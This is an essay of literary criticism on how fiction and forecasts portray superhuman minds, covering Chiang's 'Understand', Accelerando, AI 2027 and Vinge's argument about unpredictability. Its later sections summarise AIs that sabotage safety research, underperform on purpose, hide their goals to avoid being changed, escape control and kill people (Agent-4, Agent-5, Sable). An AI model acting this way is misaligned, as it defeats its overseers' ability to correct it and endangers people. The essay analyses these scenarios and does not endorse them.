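The narrator of Chiang's "Understand" is not lecturing to an audience, so the story cannot use one to explain why his account is readable. It appeared in *Asimov's Science Fiction* in August 1991 and won the magazine's readers' poll. The narrator, Leon Greco, is a hologram designer who falls through ice and suffers brain damage from lack of oxygen. Doctors repair the damage with an experimental drug, hormone K, which also makes him more intelligent. He accepts another dose, escapes from the CIA when it tries to use him, and injects himself with a fourth ampoule, which nearly kills him.

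Chiang starts with an ordinary mind, as Keyes did in "Flowers for Algernon", and makes the language more sophisticated with each dose. At first Greco is surprised by his test results. He can repeat fourteen digits, about twice the usual number, and he reads quickly through the technical books on his shelves. A little later he chats with a friend while calculating how light will reflect from a pair of gears. These abilities are easy to describe, and they prepare the reader to believe in much larger gains. According to the unsigned critical commentary *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand*, the story gets better as its narrator becomes more intelligent.

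Unlike Charlie Gordon and Roger Pollack, Greco keeps his powers until the last line, and they affect everything from his memory to his control of his glands. Chiang therefore gave up the methods that made those characters manageable to write.

Chiang does show some of Greco's thinking. While hiding from the CIA, Greco plants a program in the motor vehicle department's computer that substitutes another image whenever someone requests his photograph. He then tells his pursuers about it, reasoning that they will take this for a boast he couldn't resist and believe they can exploit his arrogance. The reader can follow the whole plan, which is good, but a clever human fugitive could have thought of it.

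Greco's more advanced thoughts appear only as claims. He says physics has "a lovely unification" but doesn't state it, and Chiang doesn't describe his discoveries in number theory. A reader's summary in Rec League's *Understand* mentions that he invents a language to help him think, but he narrates in English. He writes a poem that he compares to *Finnegans Wake* multiplied by Ezra Pound's *Cantos*, and Chiang doesn't print a line of it. What Chiang does say about the poem makes it sound more like something a human has written. Greco explains that he makes its new words by putting words from one language through the grammar of another, and *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* objects that James Joyce had already done that in *Finnegans Wake*.

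Chiang has a better technique for the highest stage, when Greco can watch his own mind working. "I see myself thinking, and I see the equations that describe my thinking," he says, and the sentence continues until the equations also describe his understanding of them. Chiang gives no equations, but the sentence loops back on itself as the thought is supposed to. Readers can follow the structure of the thought without its content, whereas Vinge's cathedral metaphor in *True Names* conveyed only size.

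Chiang could instead have printed an unreadable page. According to the commentary, writing one would be neither smart nor polite of Greco if he were addressing ordinary people. It would also prove nothing, because any author can produce such a page.

### Five words, seven words and one

Greco discovers that another patient, Reynolds, has had the same treatment. Reynolds announces himself by making five of Greco's investments fall at once, and the companies' initials rearrange to spell "GRECO". Chiang could construct this puzzle by starting from the name. The two men agree to meet in Philadelphia.

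When a superhuman character meets an equal, the writer also has to supply their conversation. Chiang handles this by describing the conversation. Reynolds speaks five words that sum up a discovery in sociology, and Greco answers with seven. Greco's first four words state how his own version differs, and the last three draw a consequence from the difference. The story doesn't quote any of these words.

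Greco and Reynolds disagree about what intelligence is for. Greco wants knowledge and beauty, and would set off a burst of new technology to get a better brain. Reynolds wants to save the world and is prepared to control it. A reader can fully understand this quarrel and take either side. As in *True Names*, the superhuman characters face moral choices on an ordinary human scale, which gives the reader something to care about besides the science.

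Chiang makes the fight itself quite physical. Before they meet, each man considers poisoned doorknobs and an attack by military satellite. Greco says that an infinite chain of second-guessing ruled these out, so Chiang does not have to write out the reasoning. Greco attacks by trying to raise Reynolds's blood pressure until the vessels in his brain burst. Reynolds works out what is happening, steadies himself within a second, and then says "Understand".

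At first the command "understand" does nothing. Reynolds has already planted a series of harmless-looking perceptions in Greco's memory, and the command prompts Greco to fit them together. The pattern they form destroys his mind, so he is killed by the same ability to see patterns that Chiang has built up throughout the story. The ending works very well as drama for that reason, and a reader can follow the mechanism in outline. But Chiang doesn't reveal the pattern. The only word of the superhuman attack he prints is "understand", an ordinary English verb that the reader already knows from the title.

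Greco's death also raises the question of whom he has been talking to, since a man whose mind is dissolving can't write a memoir. *Notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* suggests that he may have survived with a reduced mind, or that the reader is overhearing a commentary that runs automatically in his head. A reduced mind would explain the ordinary English, but nothing in the story supports the idea. An automatic commentary wouldn't explain the English unless Greco wanted ordinary people to follow his private thoughts. Lem answers the question of audience at length, while Chiang ignores it, as most first-person novelists do.

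The commentary points out that Greco never says anything Chiang could not have said, but judges that Chiang handled an impossible task well, giving enough hints of Greco's discoveries to keep Greco's claims from sounding like empty boasting. The reviewer at David's Book World wrote that "Understand", the second Chiang story he had read, began to show him why Chiang has his reputation. Both are praising an illusion of superhuman intelligence, as the commentary makes fairly clear.

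Campbell once told van Vogt that nobody could tell a good story from a superhuman character's viewpoint. "Understand" proves that claim wrong, and without using a child as the hero. If Campbell meant instead that nobody could put superhuman thoughts on the page, he was right about this story too. Chiang shows how a greater mind might feel to its owner, but when the thoughts go beyond human ability, he only reports that they occurred.

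Chiang worked hard on Campbell's problem, but he doubted Vinge's conclusion that the singularity is coming. In *Ted Chiang*, a profile for *Time*, Perrigo quotes him as calling a computer that makes itself superintelligent "a really interesting story idea". He said it was "just jarring" to hear people discuss it as something that will actually happen.

### People who read the results

Nine years after "Understand", Chiang wrote about superhuman minds from the point of view of ordinary humans. "The Evolution of Human Science", also known as "Catching Crumbs from the Table", appeared in *Nature* in June 2000. It has no characters and reads like an editorial in a scientific journal. Genetic modification has produced "metahumans", whose research is so far ahead that ordinary scientists no longer discover anything fundamentally new. Instead, they study the metahumans' work and try to interpret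 it.

This is the left-hand road in Golem's fable, but Chiang's scientists fare slightly better than Golem predicted because they can interpret some of the results, as Damien Sullivan thought people might. The unnamed editorialist also reminds readers that humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible, and that those humans "were no smarter than we". In an interview reposted by reallyducksoup (2023), the interviewer took that line as a sign of optimism, though it also means that ordinary scientists made themselves unnecessary.

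The story doesn't challenge Campbell's objection. Its narrator is an ordinary human, and the metahumans never appear directly. Chiang can leave out their discoveries without seeming evasive because the narrator doesn't fully understand them either.

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks put his superhuman machines much closer to humans. His Culture novels, published between 1987 and 2012, describe a rich galactic civilisation run by artificial intelligences called Minds, which control starships and artificial worlds. The Minds chat, tease and sulk, and many choose joking names for their ships, such as *Of Course I Still Love You*. Humans live there as well-treated guests, and no Zones keep the Minds away from them. Because the Culture is already thousands of years old, Banks didn't have to describe how anyone got through the singularity.

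The Minds are readable for much the same reason as Golem. They have to speak to humans in a form that humans can follow, although they are much more polite than Golem. Jokes also suit superhuman characters, because a joke works only if the reader can understand it, and Banks can spend a week writing one. Golem's humour is deliberately less successful. Golem tells a gifted doctoral student, "You will become a computer", and Creve has to explain that it meant something like "You will become somebody".

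In *Excession* (1996), Banks prints long exchanges among the Minds, so he can no longer say that they are simplifying for a human listener. They gossip, form factions and accuse one another of plotting. Their messages are witty and move very fast, but they read like letters between brilliant diplomats. The Minds are trying to understand an alien object far beyond their own technology, and Banks keeps it nearly silent until a short epilogue. Lem had used the same arrangement with Golem and Honest Annie. It lets the superhuman characters be puzzled by something greater that won't explain itself, which is a feeling the reader knows.

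## Accelerando (2005) and AI 2027 (2025): narratives that run through the transition

In *Marooned in Realtime* Vinge skipped the singularity, and in *A Fire Upon the Deep* he placed it at the edge of the galaxy. Other writers have started in a recognisable present and moved forward a few years at a time, to see how far they could get.

Marc Stiegler did this early in "The Gentle Seduction", one of the first stories to use Vinge's word "singularity". The heroine, who has no interest in technology, hears about the singularity from a man who loves it, and lives long enough to meet everything he described, including rejuvenation, tiny robots in the blood and a headband that links her brain to computers. Leveau-Vallier (2016), in a work also titled *The Gentle Seduction*, summarises her reaction: each device worries her until she tries it, "And then, it just didn't seem to matter". The collection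 named after the story, *The Gentle Seduction* (Stiegler, 1990), also includes his essay "Hypermedia and the Singularity".

That refrain is useful to Stiegler because it lets him avoid describing what the woman comes to know. Before each step she has ordinary human doubts, which he can write. Afterwards her mind has changed, and he only has to report that the old worry has gone. By the end, a Goodreads reader writes, she is no longer just climbing a mountain but guiding civilisations across the stars. Stiegler writes that a constant singing holds her mind together "no matter how many different things she might do at one time". He uses the singing as Vinge uses the cathedral in *True Names*, to convey that there are many thoughts without saying what any of them is. The line became the title of a MetaFilter discussion, *The constant undertone of the singing formed the theme that bound her*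 (2010), in which one reader called the story among the best they had ever read, another pretended to retch, and a third replied with the refrain.

### One family, nine stories

Charles Stross, a British novelist and former programmer, tried the same thing on a much larger scale. *Asimov's Science Fiction* published his nine linked stories between 2001 and 2004, and he joined them into a novel, *Accelerando*, in 2005. The title is a musical instruction to speed up. The book follows three generations of one family, starting with Manfred Macx, who gives away business ideas for a living, and continuing with his daughter Amber and her son Sirhan. The gaps between the first four chapters grow from three years to five to about ten, and the last chapter takes place centuries later.

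The early chapters are ordinary extrapolation, some of which can be traced to its source. In the opening story, uploaded lobsters phone Manfred and ask for help getting away from humanity. Stross took the idea from an article about scientists in San Diego who had built an electronic version of a small piece of a spiny lobster's nervous system. A *Popular Science* reporter tracked down the scientists for *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* (2004) and learned that the piece contained fourteen neurons. One biologist had spent twenty-five years understanding those neurons, and copying them electronically took two more. Stross made a big jump from fourteen neurons to a whole lobster, but readers can identify the research he started from.

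At this stage Manfred is ahead of nearly everyone, and the narration stays close to him. In the third chapter of *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005), a mugger in motorised boots steals the equipment that stores much of Manfred's memory. Manfred sits on the cobbles holding his head and wonders what has happened. The theft shows how much of his mind was outside his skull. Vinge had done something similar with Roger Pollack, whose enlarged mind is easiest to understand as it shrinks.

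Then the family begins to fall behind, and Stross increasingly interrupts their story with what amount to news bulletins about the solar system. He measures progress by comparing the brainpower of the babies born each day with that of the processors manufactured each day. The two are nearly equal at the start of the second chapter. By the fourth, processors have ten thousand times the computing power of the entire human race. The steadily rising number gives the reader a strong sense of speed without Stross having to know what the processors are thinking about.

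A bulletin in the middle chapter of *Accelerando*, reprinted in the LessWrong post *Accelerando as a slow, reasonably nice takeoff story*, announces "the moment of maximum change". Machines have taken Mercury apart and turned it into computers. Ten billion people are alive, each with about a billion software agents, and eight in ten have joined the transformation. The beings who used to be human plan to convert everything in the solar system except the Sun into processors. These would hold at least a billion trillion minds, as many as a galaxy with ten billion people living around every star.

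Amber isn't there to see it because she has left for a brown dwarf three light-years away, one of sixty-three uploaded people aboard a starship the size of a soft-drink can. Stross sends his viewpoint characters away for the central event of his book, much as Vinge shut his own in bobbles. While they are gone, the reader sees the solar system only through the bulletins, which have no viewpoint character in the usual sense.

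On the ship, a journalist asks three of the crew when they think the singularity took place. One says four years ago and another says 2016. The third, who is by then a computer program drinking a baby jellyfish cocktail, says the whole idea is silly. The comic scene fits Hans Moravec's remark to Vinge that the change would look smooth to anyone taking part.

The travellers come home bankrupt because the minds near the Sun have adopted a new kind of economics in which humans can't compete. The family ends up among refugees in cities that float in Saturn's atmosphere. In the eighth chapter, Stross explains their situation through a list of frequently asked questions for newly resurrected people. Earlier, readers learned about the future by following Manfred, who understood it, but now the characters need it explained to them too.

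### Nonsense, scams and a cat

*Accelerando* contains many kinds of non-human minds, most of them not superhuman. The lobsters are rather simple. The Wunch, aliens the crew meets at the brown dwarf, are third-rate thieves. Another alien, in the form of a giant slug, is a corporation that Stross describes as a cross between a pyramid scheme and an advance-fee fraud. The slug is a clever choice because readers already deal with corporations that know more than any one person and don't have readers' interests at heart, and they can dislike one without following its reasoning.

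The real posthumans, whom the refugees call the Vile Offspring, live in the shells of computers around the Sun. A bulletin says that their thoughts are "as far beyond human imagination as a microprocessor is beyond a nematode worm", a comparison that serves the same purpose as Vinge's dog and goldfish. The bulletin explains that outsiders can't know what is going on inside because far more happens there than any link could carry out. But lack of bandwidth would also prevent a human from following a very large number of *ordinary* conversations, so it doesn't establish that any single thought in there would be too hard to understand.

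Stross comes closest to showing one of these thoughts when some of the minds remember Amber's ship. He describes them as "colorless green ideas adrift in furious sleep", rearranging a sentence that the linguist Noam Chomsky invented in the 1950s to show that words can be grammatical and still mean nothing. Using famous nonsense in place of superhuman thinking is funny and also quite honest. A moment later the ideas start negotiating for access to some of Amber's property, and everyone can understand them again.

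When Stross does give the posthumans a reason for something, readers can argue with it. In the novel they never spread to other stars, because anyone who left the crowded, fast-moving centre would be obsolete before arriving. A commenter on the LessWrong post disagreed, suggesting that even if nobody there could look more than a moment ahead, they could trade a chain of contracts, each valued for the slightly later contract it leads to, with the last giving ownership of a distant star. The star would then be worth something today. Whether or not the scheme would work, a human thought of it and minds a trillion times more complex apparently hadn't. An author can avoid this risk only by leaving superhuman decisions unexplained.

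The novel has one more superhuman mind, which many readers miss. Aineko starts out as Manfred's robot cat. Stross explained in *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003), an online discussion, that he made the name by turning Aibo, Sony's robot dog, into an "AI cat". In the comments under the LessWrong post, he said that Aineko narrates the whole book and is really a superhuman machine, which has worked out that people are easier to manipulate if they think they are dealing with a pet. He added that the human survivors in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko is running for its own purposes. The poster, who had just compiled long extracts from the novel, replied that he had missed this, or perhaps forgotten it.

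If Aineko is the narrator, a superhuman character tells all of *Accelerando*, and Campbell was wrong again. The prose would be readable because the cat would have adjusted it for us, which is the reason Lem gave for Golem's lectures. But a careful reader can finish the book without suspecting any of this, so nothing in it can have required a greater-than-human mind to write. Stross adds menace by naming the narrator. The cat is a superman in disguise, one of the methods Vinge listed when he wrote about Campbell's letter, but the disguise also hides its superiority.

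### How far Stross claimed to see

When Lightspeed asked Vinge for the best treatment of the singularity in fiction, he chose *Accelerando*. He called it probably "the most courageous walkthrough" and said it followed events from the 2010s to the 2070s. According to Vinge, Stross had said that by the time the book reached the 2070s, he was no longer seriously claiming that the world after the singularity would be like his description. Vinge suspected that after several decades of such change, a writer or reader of our time could not understand the world.

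Vinge, who reported the remark, had his own reasons to like it, but the book supports it. The style changes at about the points where one would expect an author to start having trouble imagining his subject. If Stross had kept up a confident style to the end, readers could not have told where the extrapolation stopped.

Critics have tended to contrast Vinge with Stross. *Two Posthumanisms, Three Singularities*, a chapter from an academic book, contrasts Vinge, who says he is powerless to describe the singularity, with Stross and the American writer Rudy Rucker, who grab the premise "with both hands and hang on for dear life". That describes Stross's manner fairly, but his methods at the crucial moments are closer to Vinge's, since he also removes his characters before the peak and has them look at the posthumans from outside. SF Encyclopedia points out that these witnesses keep their essential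 humanity however often they are copied and reincarnated.

"Nightfall", the sixth chapter of *Accelerando*, also keeps the greater minds entirely offstage. Amber's crew are trapped inside another civilisation's shells of computers. The builders have disappeared, leaving a ruin full of scavengers and runaway corporations that try to use the newcomers as money. Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* complains that few stories about the singularity are both alien and comprehensible, but says that "Nightfall" definitely conveys the strangeness.

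### Did the idea haunt other writers?

Vinge wrote in *Omni* in 1983 that the singularity already haunted a number of science-fiction writers. *Accelerando* made the subject fashionable enough to test his claim. By 2007, *Humanity 2.0* in The American Interest was calling it the quintessential novel of "the Singularity genre". A contributor to Singularity Weblog's *The Value of Science Fiction in Understanding the Singularity* wrote that the novel had changed how they thought about the entire field of science fiction.

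*Popular Science* reported in 2004 that science fiction was having a crisis of confidence. Most recent books were fantasies, alternate histories or adventures set in something like the year 12,000, whose authors said little about how anyone had got there. Only a few writers were trying to imagine the next several decades. "We're staring into a fogbank," Stross told the magazine. Three years later, *Reason* found that many of the best writers were unwilling to speculate more than twenty years ahead, because accelerating technology had made traditional far futures look short-sighted.

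These reports disagree about whether writers were avoiding the near future or the distant one. Both could be right if some writers set their stories before a gap and others set theirs after it. The gap would run from about 2025 to a time too distant for anyone to check, which is roughly where Vinge's wall stood. But many writers were still publishing interstellar adventures, so the singularity had not made such stories impossible to write or sell.

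Writers may also avoid the future for reasons unrelated to superhuman intelligence, such as a dislike of computers. The anthropologist Judith Berman, whom *Popular Science* quotes, surveyed stories published in 1999 and found many of them nostalgic and wary of new technology. Cory Doctorow, who often wrote with Stross, made light of the difficulty in an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation site. He says writers "occasionally mutter" about how hard it is to tell a story set after the singularity, and calls the idea "a neat conceit to write around".

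Other people made fun of the singularity, in jokes that depend on readers already knowing the idea. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes a 1994 piece in the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* that treats enthusiasm for it as an illness, whose victims explain that it is pointless to work in doomed industries such as microelectronics. In *Charles Stross Attains Posthuman Status*, published in the trade magazine *Locus* on April Fools' Day 2005, du Flippi reported that Stross had stopped being human at 1:07 the previous afternoon, when he acquired a new Sony games console. Stross and Doctorow later used the best-known joke about the subject as the title of their comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, about a Welshman who hates technology and has to do jury service.

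In a 2012 lecture, Vinge gave a more practical account of the pressure on writers. He said science-fiction writers were the first profession to feel the singularity's effects, whether or not it ever happens, because some of their readers think it very likely. An author who claims to be realistic but leaves it out is in trouble with those readers. This account is easier to believe than the one in *Omni* because it doesn't depend on writers privately feeling dread. Even a writer who thought the idea was rubbish would have had to deal with it.

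Stross's career is good evidence for that. In the LessWrong discussion he describes himself as something of a sceptic and calls the movement that grew up around the singularity a re-creation of Christianity. Since 2015 he has been working on a space adventure with no singularity, no uploading and no superhuman machines that human-level minds could find a way to build. He also has to allow his characters faster-than-light travel, or he would have "a bucket-of-crabs trapped on a single planet". An author in the 1950s could have written about interstellar travel without mentioning any of this, but Stross has to write the singularity out of the plot even though he no longer expects it.

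### AI 2027: a forecast in the form of a story

Vinge told *Popular Science* that a good science-fiction story is like running a simulation, and that readers can later recognise a real event as one of the early symptoms of "scenario Z". Some people who worry about artificial intelligence have taken this literally. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a year-by-year history of the future up to 2026. In April 2025 he and four colleagues went further with *AI 2027*. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would follow, and once threw the result away and started again. They also ran about twenty-five role-playing exercises. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to be more readable, and the others credit him with the fun parts.

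AI 2027 begins in the middle of 2025 with unreliable software assistants. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each of its systems to help build the next, as in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about fifty times faster than a person, so a year passes for them every week. This is weak superhumanity, and it leaves plenty to write about, because everyone has some idea of what a large staff can do in a year. AI 2027 adds that a single copy at human speed would still be better at AI research than any human, but it gives no example of that copy's research.

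AI 2027 has a good excuse for leaving out its AIs' thoughts, one not available to earlier writers in quite this form. From Agent-3 onwards, the systems reason in long lists of numbers instead of words, so their human supervisors can't read their thoughts. Agent-4's private language is as opaque to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. Much of the narration follows the humans, so it can't quote the AIs' reasoning. Lem had Creve leave out the parts of Golem's record that nobody would understand, but in AI 2027 the omission follows from how the AIs work.

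The scene that best answers Campbell's objection is the one in which Agent-4 comes under suspicion. It has been secretly sabotaging research that might be used to control its successor. Copies of Agent-3 notice that Agent-4 gets better at some of these tasks when someone adds random noise to its workings, as though it had been trying to do them badly. This clue lets a less intelligent character catch a more intelligent one, and the reader can see why it works without knowing how the sabotage was done.

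The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down, builds systems that people can understand, and keeps some control. In the other, Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which charms the government, strikes a bargain with its Chinese rival and eventually kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. The narrative moves faster as its AIs become more capable. It gives Agent-4 a plot with memos and a committee vote, but for its successors it mostly reports results, such as factories, treaties and a plague.

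Kokotajlo and his colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call their project "an impossible task", compare it to predicting the course of a third world war, and say it is worth attempting for the same reason that armies play war games. They also warn that their account is much less firmly based after 2026, because from then on the machines' own research drives events. Stross gave his equivalent warning in an interview or a conversation, whereas *AI 2027* includes it in the text, at the point where it applies.

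In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the leading machine in AI 2027 gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. He argued, for example, that if technology can cure most diseases by 2029, people should also be much harder to kill with a virus. Buterin was criticising the forecast, but novelists will recognise the problem. AI 2027 had to include brilliant moves for one side, and inventing brilliant replies for the other takes a great deal of extra work.

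The LessWrong post about *Accelerando* criticizes this type of story in general for a different reason. It says that many people who imagine a gradual transition picture only the early part, when events are still comprehensible, and have no concrete idea of what comes after. A commenter recommended a podcast that was supposed to go further, but the writer replied that it also stopped too early. He wanted to see things thirty years on, after they had been extremely strange for a long time. *AI 2027* doesn't extend that far, since both of its endings conclude by about 2030.

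AI 2027 was updated in November 2025 with a note that its authors didn't know exactly when such machines would arrive. They had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The note affects how readers should interpret the scenario's dates, but not whether Agent-4 thinks like something smarter than the people who invented it.

### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put a story in the middle of their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In it, a company called Galvanic runs its new AI system, Sable, overnight on 200,000 processors to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable does most of its reasoning in numbers that its makers can't read. During the night it realises that its aims differ from theirs and that they will change it if they find out, so it hides what it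 has learned and later escapes. It steals money, acquires human helpers and releases a virus that causes cancers. People then give machines more and more computing power in the hope of a cure.

The reader is much closer to Sable than to Agent-4. Yudkowsky and Soares say what Sable wants, what it fears and why it chooses one plan over another, which makes it very nearly a viewpoint character. They can do this partly because they constrain it. Sable could try to build something cleverer than itself, but the new mind might not share its aims, which is the same problem its makers faced. It therefore puts this off, and for most of the story it remains a fast, patient and very well-informed schemer, a character that two clever people can write. It becomes vastly superhuman only near the end, and after that Yudkowsky and Soares describe what happens to the planet and say little about Sable's thoughts.

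They tell the story to make one route to the ending vivid, not to predict what a real system would do. They think the ending is much easier to foresee than the route. By their own argument, the story should also be a poor guide to Sable's abilities, since a greater mind might reject any plan they could think of in favor of a better one.

Alexander reviewed the book that month and thought this part sounded like unnecessarily dramatic science fiction. The sudden technical advance that makes Sable so much more capable than earlier systems particularly bothered him. He did not object to such stories in general, having co-written *AI 2027*, in which AI progress is smoother. But some of the drama is difficult to avoid. Readers who hear that a superhuman machine would defeat them ask how. If the author answers with burglary and blackmail, as Yudkowsky and Soares did for as long as they could, readers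 can think of ways to stop the machine. If the answer is a technology they have never heard of, it sounds made up.

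## Does a limit on writers also limit forecasters?

Yudkowsky and Soares thought they could foresee how their story would end, though not how Sable would get there. If Vinge was right in his *Omni* essay, they should have been unable to foresee either. His reasoning from novelists to everyone else comes to five steps:

1. No author can produce reasoning better than the author's own.
2. A superhuman character's reasoning is better than any author's.
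3. So no author can write out that character's reasoning.
4. Predicting what an agent will do requires reproducing its reasoning.
5. So nobody can foresee a world that superhuman agents make.

Steps 1 to 3 are Campbell's objection. Step 4 extends it from fiction to history, and Vinge relied on it without stating it.

He also believed, though the five steps don't establish it, that people like us would fail to understand such a world even while living in it. He supported this by contrasting Mark Twain, who could understand our world without having foreseen it, with the goldfish, which could do neither. He changed the animal over the years and told Reason that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

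### How an author can cheat

Step 1 is true of an author who works alone, at the character's speed, and without knowing the answer in advance, but novelists don't work that way.

One advantage writers have over their characters is time. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, according to *Vinge's Law*. That is an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily. A month of eight-hour days contains about 860,000 seconds, so a novelist who spends a month on one second of a character's thinking comes close to the millionfold advantage that Vinge gave the prisoner in his 1993 paper.

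Novelists can also get help. *Characters Who Are Smarter Than You Are*, an episode of the Writing Excuses podcast for working writers, recommends borrowing knowledge from experts and having other characters treat someone as very clever so that readers accept it. That advice is sound, but it makes readers believe in the character's intelligence without showing any.

An author can also build a puzzle from its answer, as Conan Doyle did for Holmes. Suppose a novelist picks two prime numbers, 101 and 113, and multiplies them to get 11,413. A stranger in the story reads out the number, and the heroine immediately names its factors. The novelist did one easy multiplication, but a reader who looks for the factors by dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on won't find one until the twenty-sixth prime.

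The trick is much more powerful with bigger primes. In 2020, researchers used about 2,700 years of processor time to factor one 250-digit number, but a computer can make another such number in a moment by multiplying two primes. A novelist could print one, have the heroine factor it quickly, and invite readers to check the multiplication. Her answer would be correct, and no human could have found it unaided. But to have her explain how she did it, the novelist would need a new method of factoring. The trick produces a superhuman result without any superhuman reasoning, so step 1 still holds.

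Yudkowsky listed some related tricks in a guide to writing intelligent characters, a series of Tumblr posts that katydee (2014), in *[LINK] Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, recommended to LessWrong readers. An author can plant whatever the hero will need in earlier chapters, and can choose only problems the hero is able to solve. The author can also decree that a plan works because it seems good, although in life many plans that seem good fail. Yudkowsky thought these tricks let a writer get out somewhat more intelligence than he puts in, but added, "You cannot get something for nothing." (A commenter on katydee's post reported that Wildbow, who writes very long and popular serials online, was shown the guide and replied that he just did what felt natural.)

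These tricks, like the extra months and the expert help, are more useful for portraying weak superhumanity than strong. Working backwards requires a problem that is easier to set than to solve, and few of the problems people would bring to a superhuman mind are like that. A novelist can't start from a cure for ageing and then conceal it, because the novelist doesn't know one.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

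Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, and chess shows why. Chess federations rate players by a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If a player's rating is *d* points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect half a point each. A player rated 400 points lower expects 1/(1 + 10), or about 0.09. That average could come from nine wins in a hundred games, from eighteen draws, or from some mixture, so the stronger player wins between about 82 and 91 games in every hundred. At a difference of 800 points, the weaker player expects about one point in a hundred games.

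Someone using this formula needs two numbers, both from the players' past results. He doesn't have to reproduce either player's reasoning, or even know the rules of chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines all the world's grandmasters conferring for a day over each move against AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play. The writer would bet a life's savings that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before the grandmasters won one, but admits that no one can understand some of its moves.

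Yudkowsky developed this point in several pieces, two of which he named after Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that in a game too complicated for perfect play, a weaker player can't predict a stronger one's exact moves, because anyone who could would play just as well by copying the predictions. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves. A reader objected that a person could work through the program with pencil and paper. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Someone checking one position a minute without sleeping would need about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its play.

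The engineers still knew that Deep Blue would try to win. In *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky uses the title phrase for the odd state of mind in which we grow less sure of an agent's actions, and surer of their outcome, as the agent gets cleverer. His example is an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each turn, a spectator estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. If there are twenty and she has no idea which it will choose, she gives each of them 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, weighted by her percentages. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet she rightly expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a bizarre move, it has probably found something she missed, while RandomBlue's bizarre moves are only bad luck. Her forecast of any single move leaves out her knowledge that Deep Blue chooses its moves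 in order to win and does so well.

People rely on the same kind of knowledge every day. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident of the destination. One commenter objected that a pinball's path is also unpredictable, although everyone knows which hole it will end in. Another replied that the chances of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball ends, while predicting the result of Kasparov's game also requires knowing that he is trying to win. A third found the idea unremarkable, since someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees knows next week's temperature but not when the heating will come on. The thermostat example makes Yudkowsky's idea somewhat less mysterious, but it strengthens the case against step 4, because a forecast that works for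 a thermostat clearly doesn't depend on matching anyone's intelligence.

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky had already separated two claims he attributed to Vinge's school of thought. The core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after such minds appear is "absolutely unpredictable", because one would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know its moves. The chess examples refute the strong claim as he phrased it but do not affect the core claim.

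But chess is an unusually helpful example. The spectator knows that Deep Blue is built to win. If engineers had built an equally strong program to prolong games as much as possible, she would predict the wrong result no matter how highly she rated its ability. She also knows what counts as a move. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. The Elo formula also needs a record of earlier games, which the first superhuman mind in any new field would not have.

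Unlike chess, history has no agreed goal or list of legal moves, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues had to assume what their machines wanted before they could give *AI 2027* an ending. An observer who doesn't know a mind's goals can still infer something, however. Yudkowsky imagines people finding a huge alien machine that contains superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, and that something intelligent put them there, without knowing what the electricity was for. That guess would be useful, though much vaguer than a prediction of who will win a chess match.

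### The 1998 symposium

Vinge's critics had made some of these points to him directly. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to each, and a two-week public discussion followed on a mailing list. Vinge noticed that this group mainly disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas most people he met doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

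The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the claim was much stronger than its supporters realised. If nothing we did now had foreseeable effects after the singularity, he argued, we would have no reason to try to make it go well. He forecast, among other things, that superhuman minds would spread through space in a growing sphere. He also thought that the world would come to reflect the values of whoever built them, so forecasters should study the builders. This gives forecasters a known goal, like the one that makes chess predictable, but only if the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intended, and Bostrom allowed that they might fail. He also granted that someone could know what purpose a future world served without being able to imagine living in it.

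The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" meant. Nobody was certain before the 1996 American election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but nobody sensible thought the two equally likely to win. Nielsen also expected physics to rule out many futures. In 1982, for example, researchers proved from facts known since the 1920s that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so even a superhuman mind can't build one. Vinge agreed that this counted against a claim he had once made, or had perhaps given to a character, that people after the singularity could reach any goal a human can state and measure. Tunc Blumenthal says something close to this in *Marooned in Realtime*.

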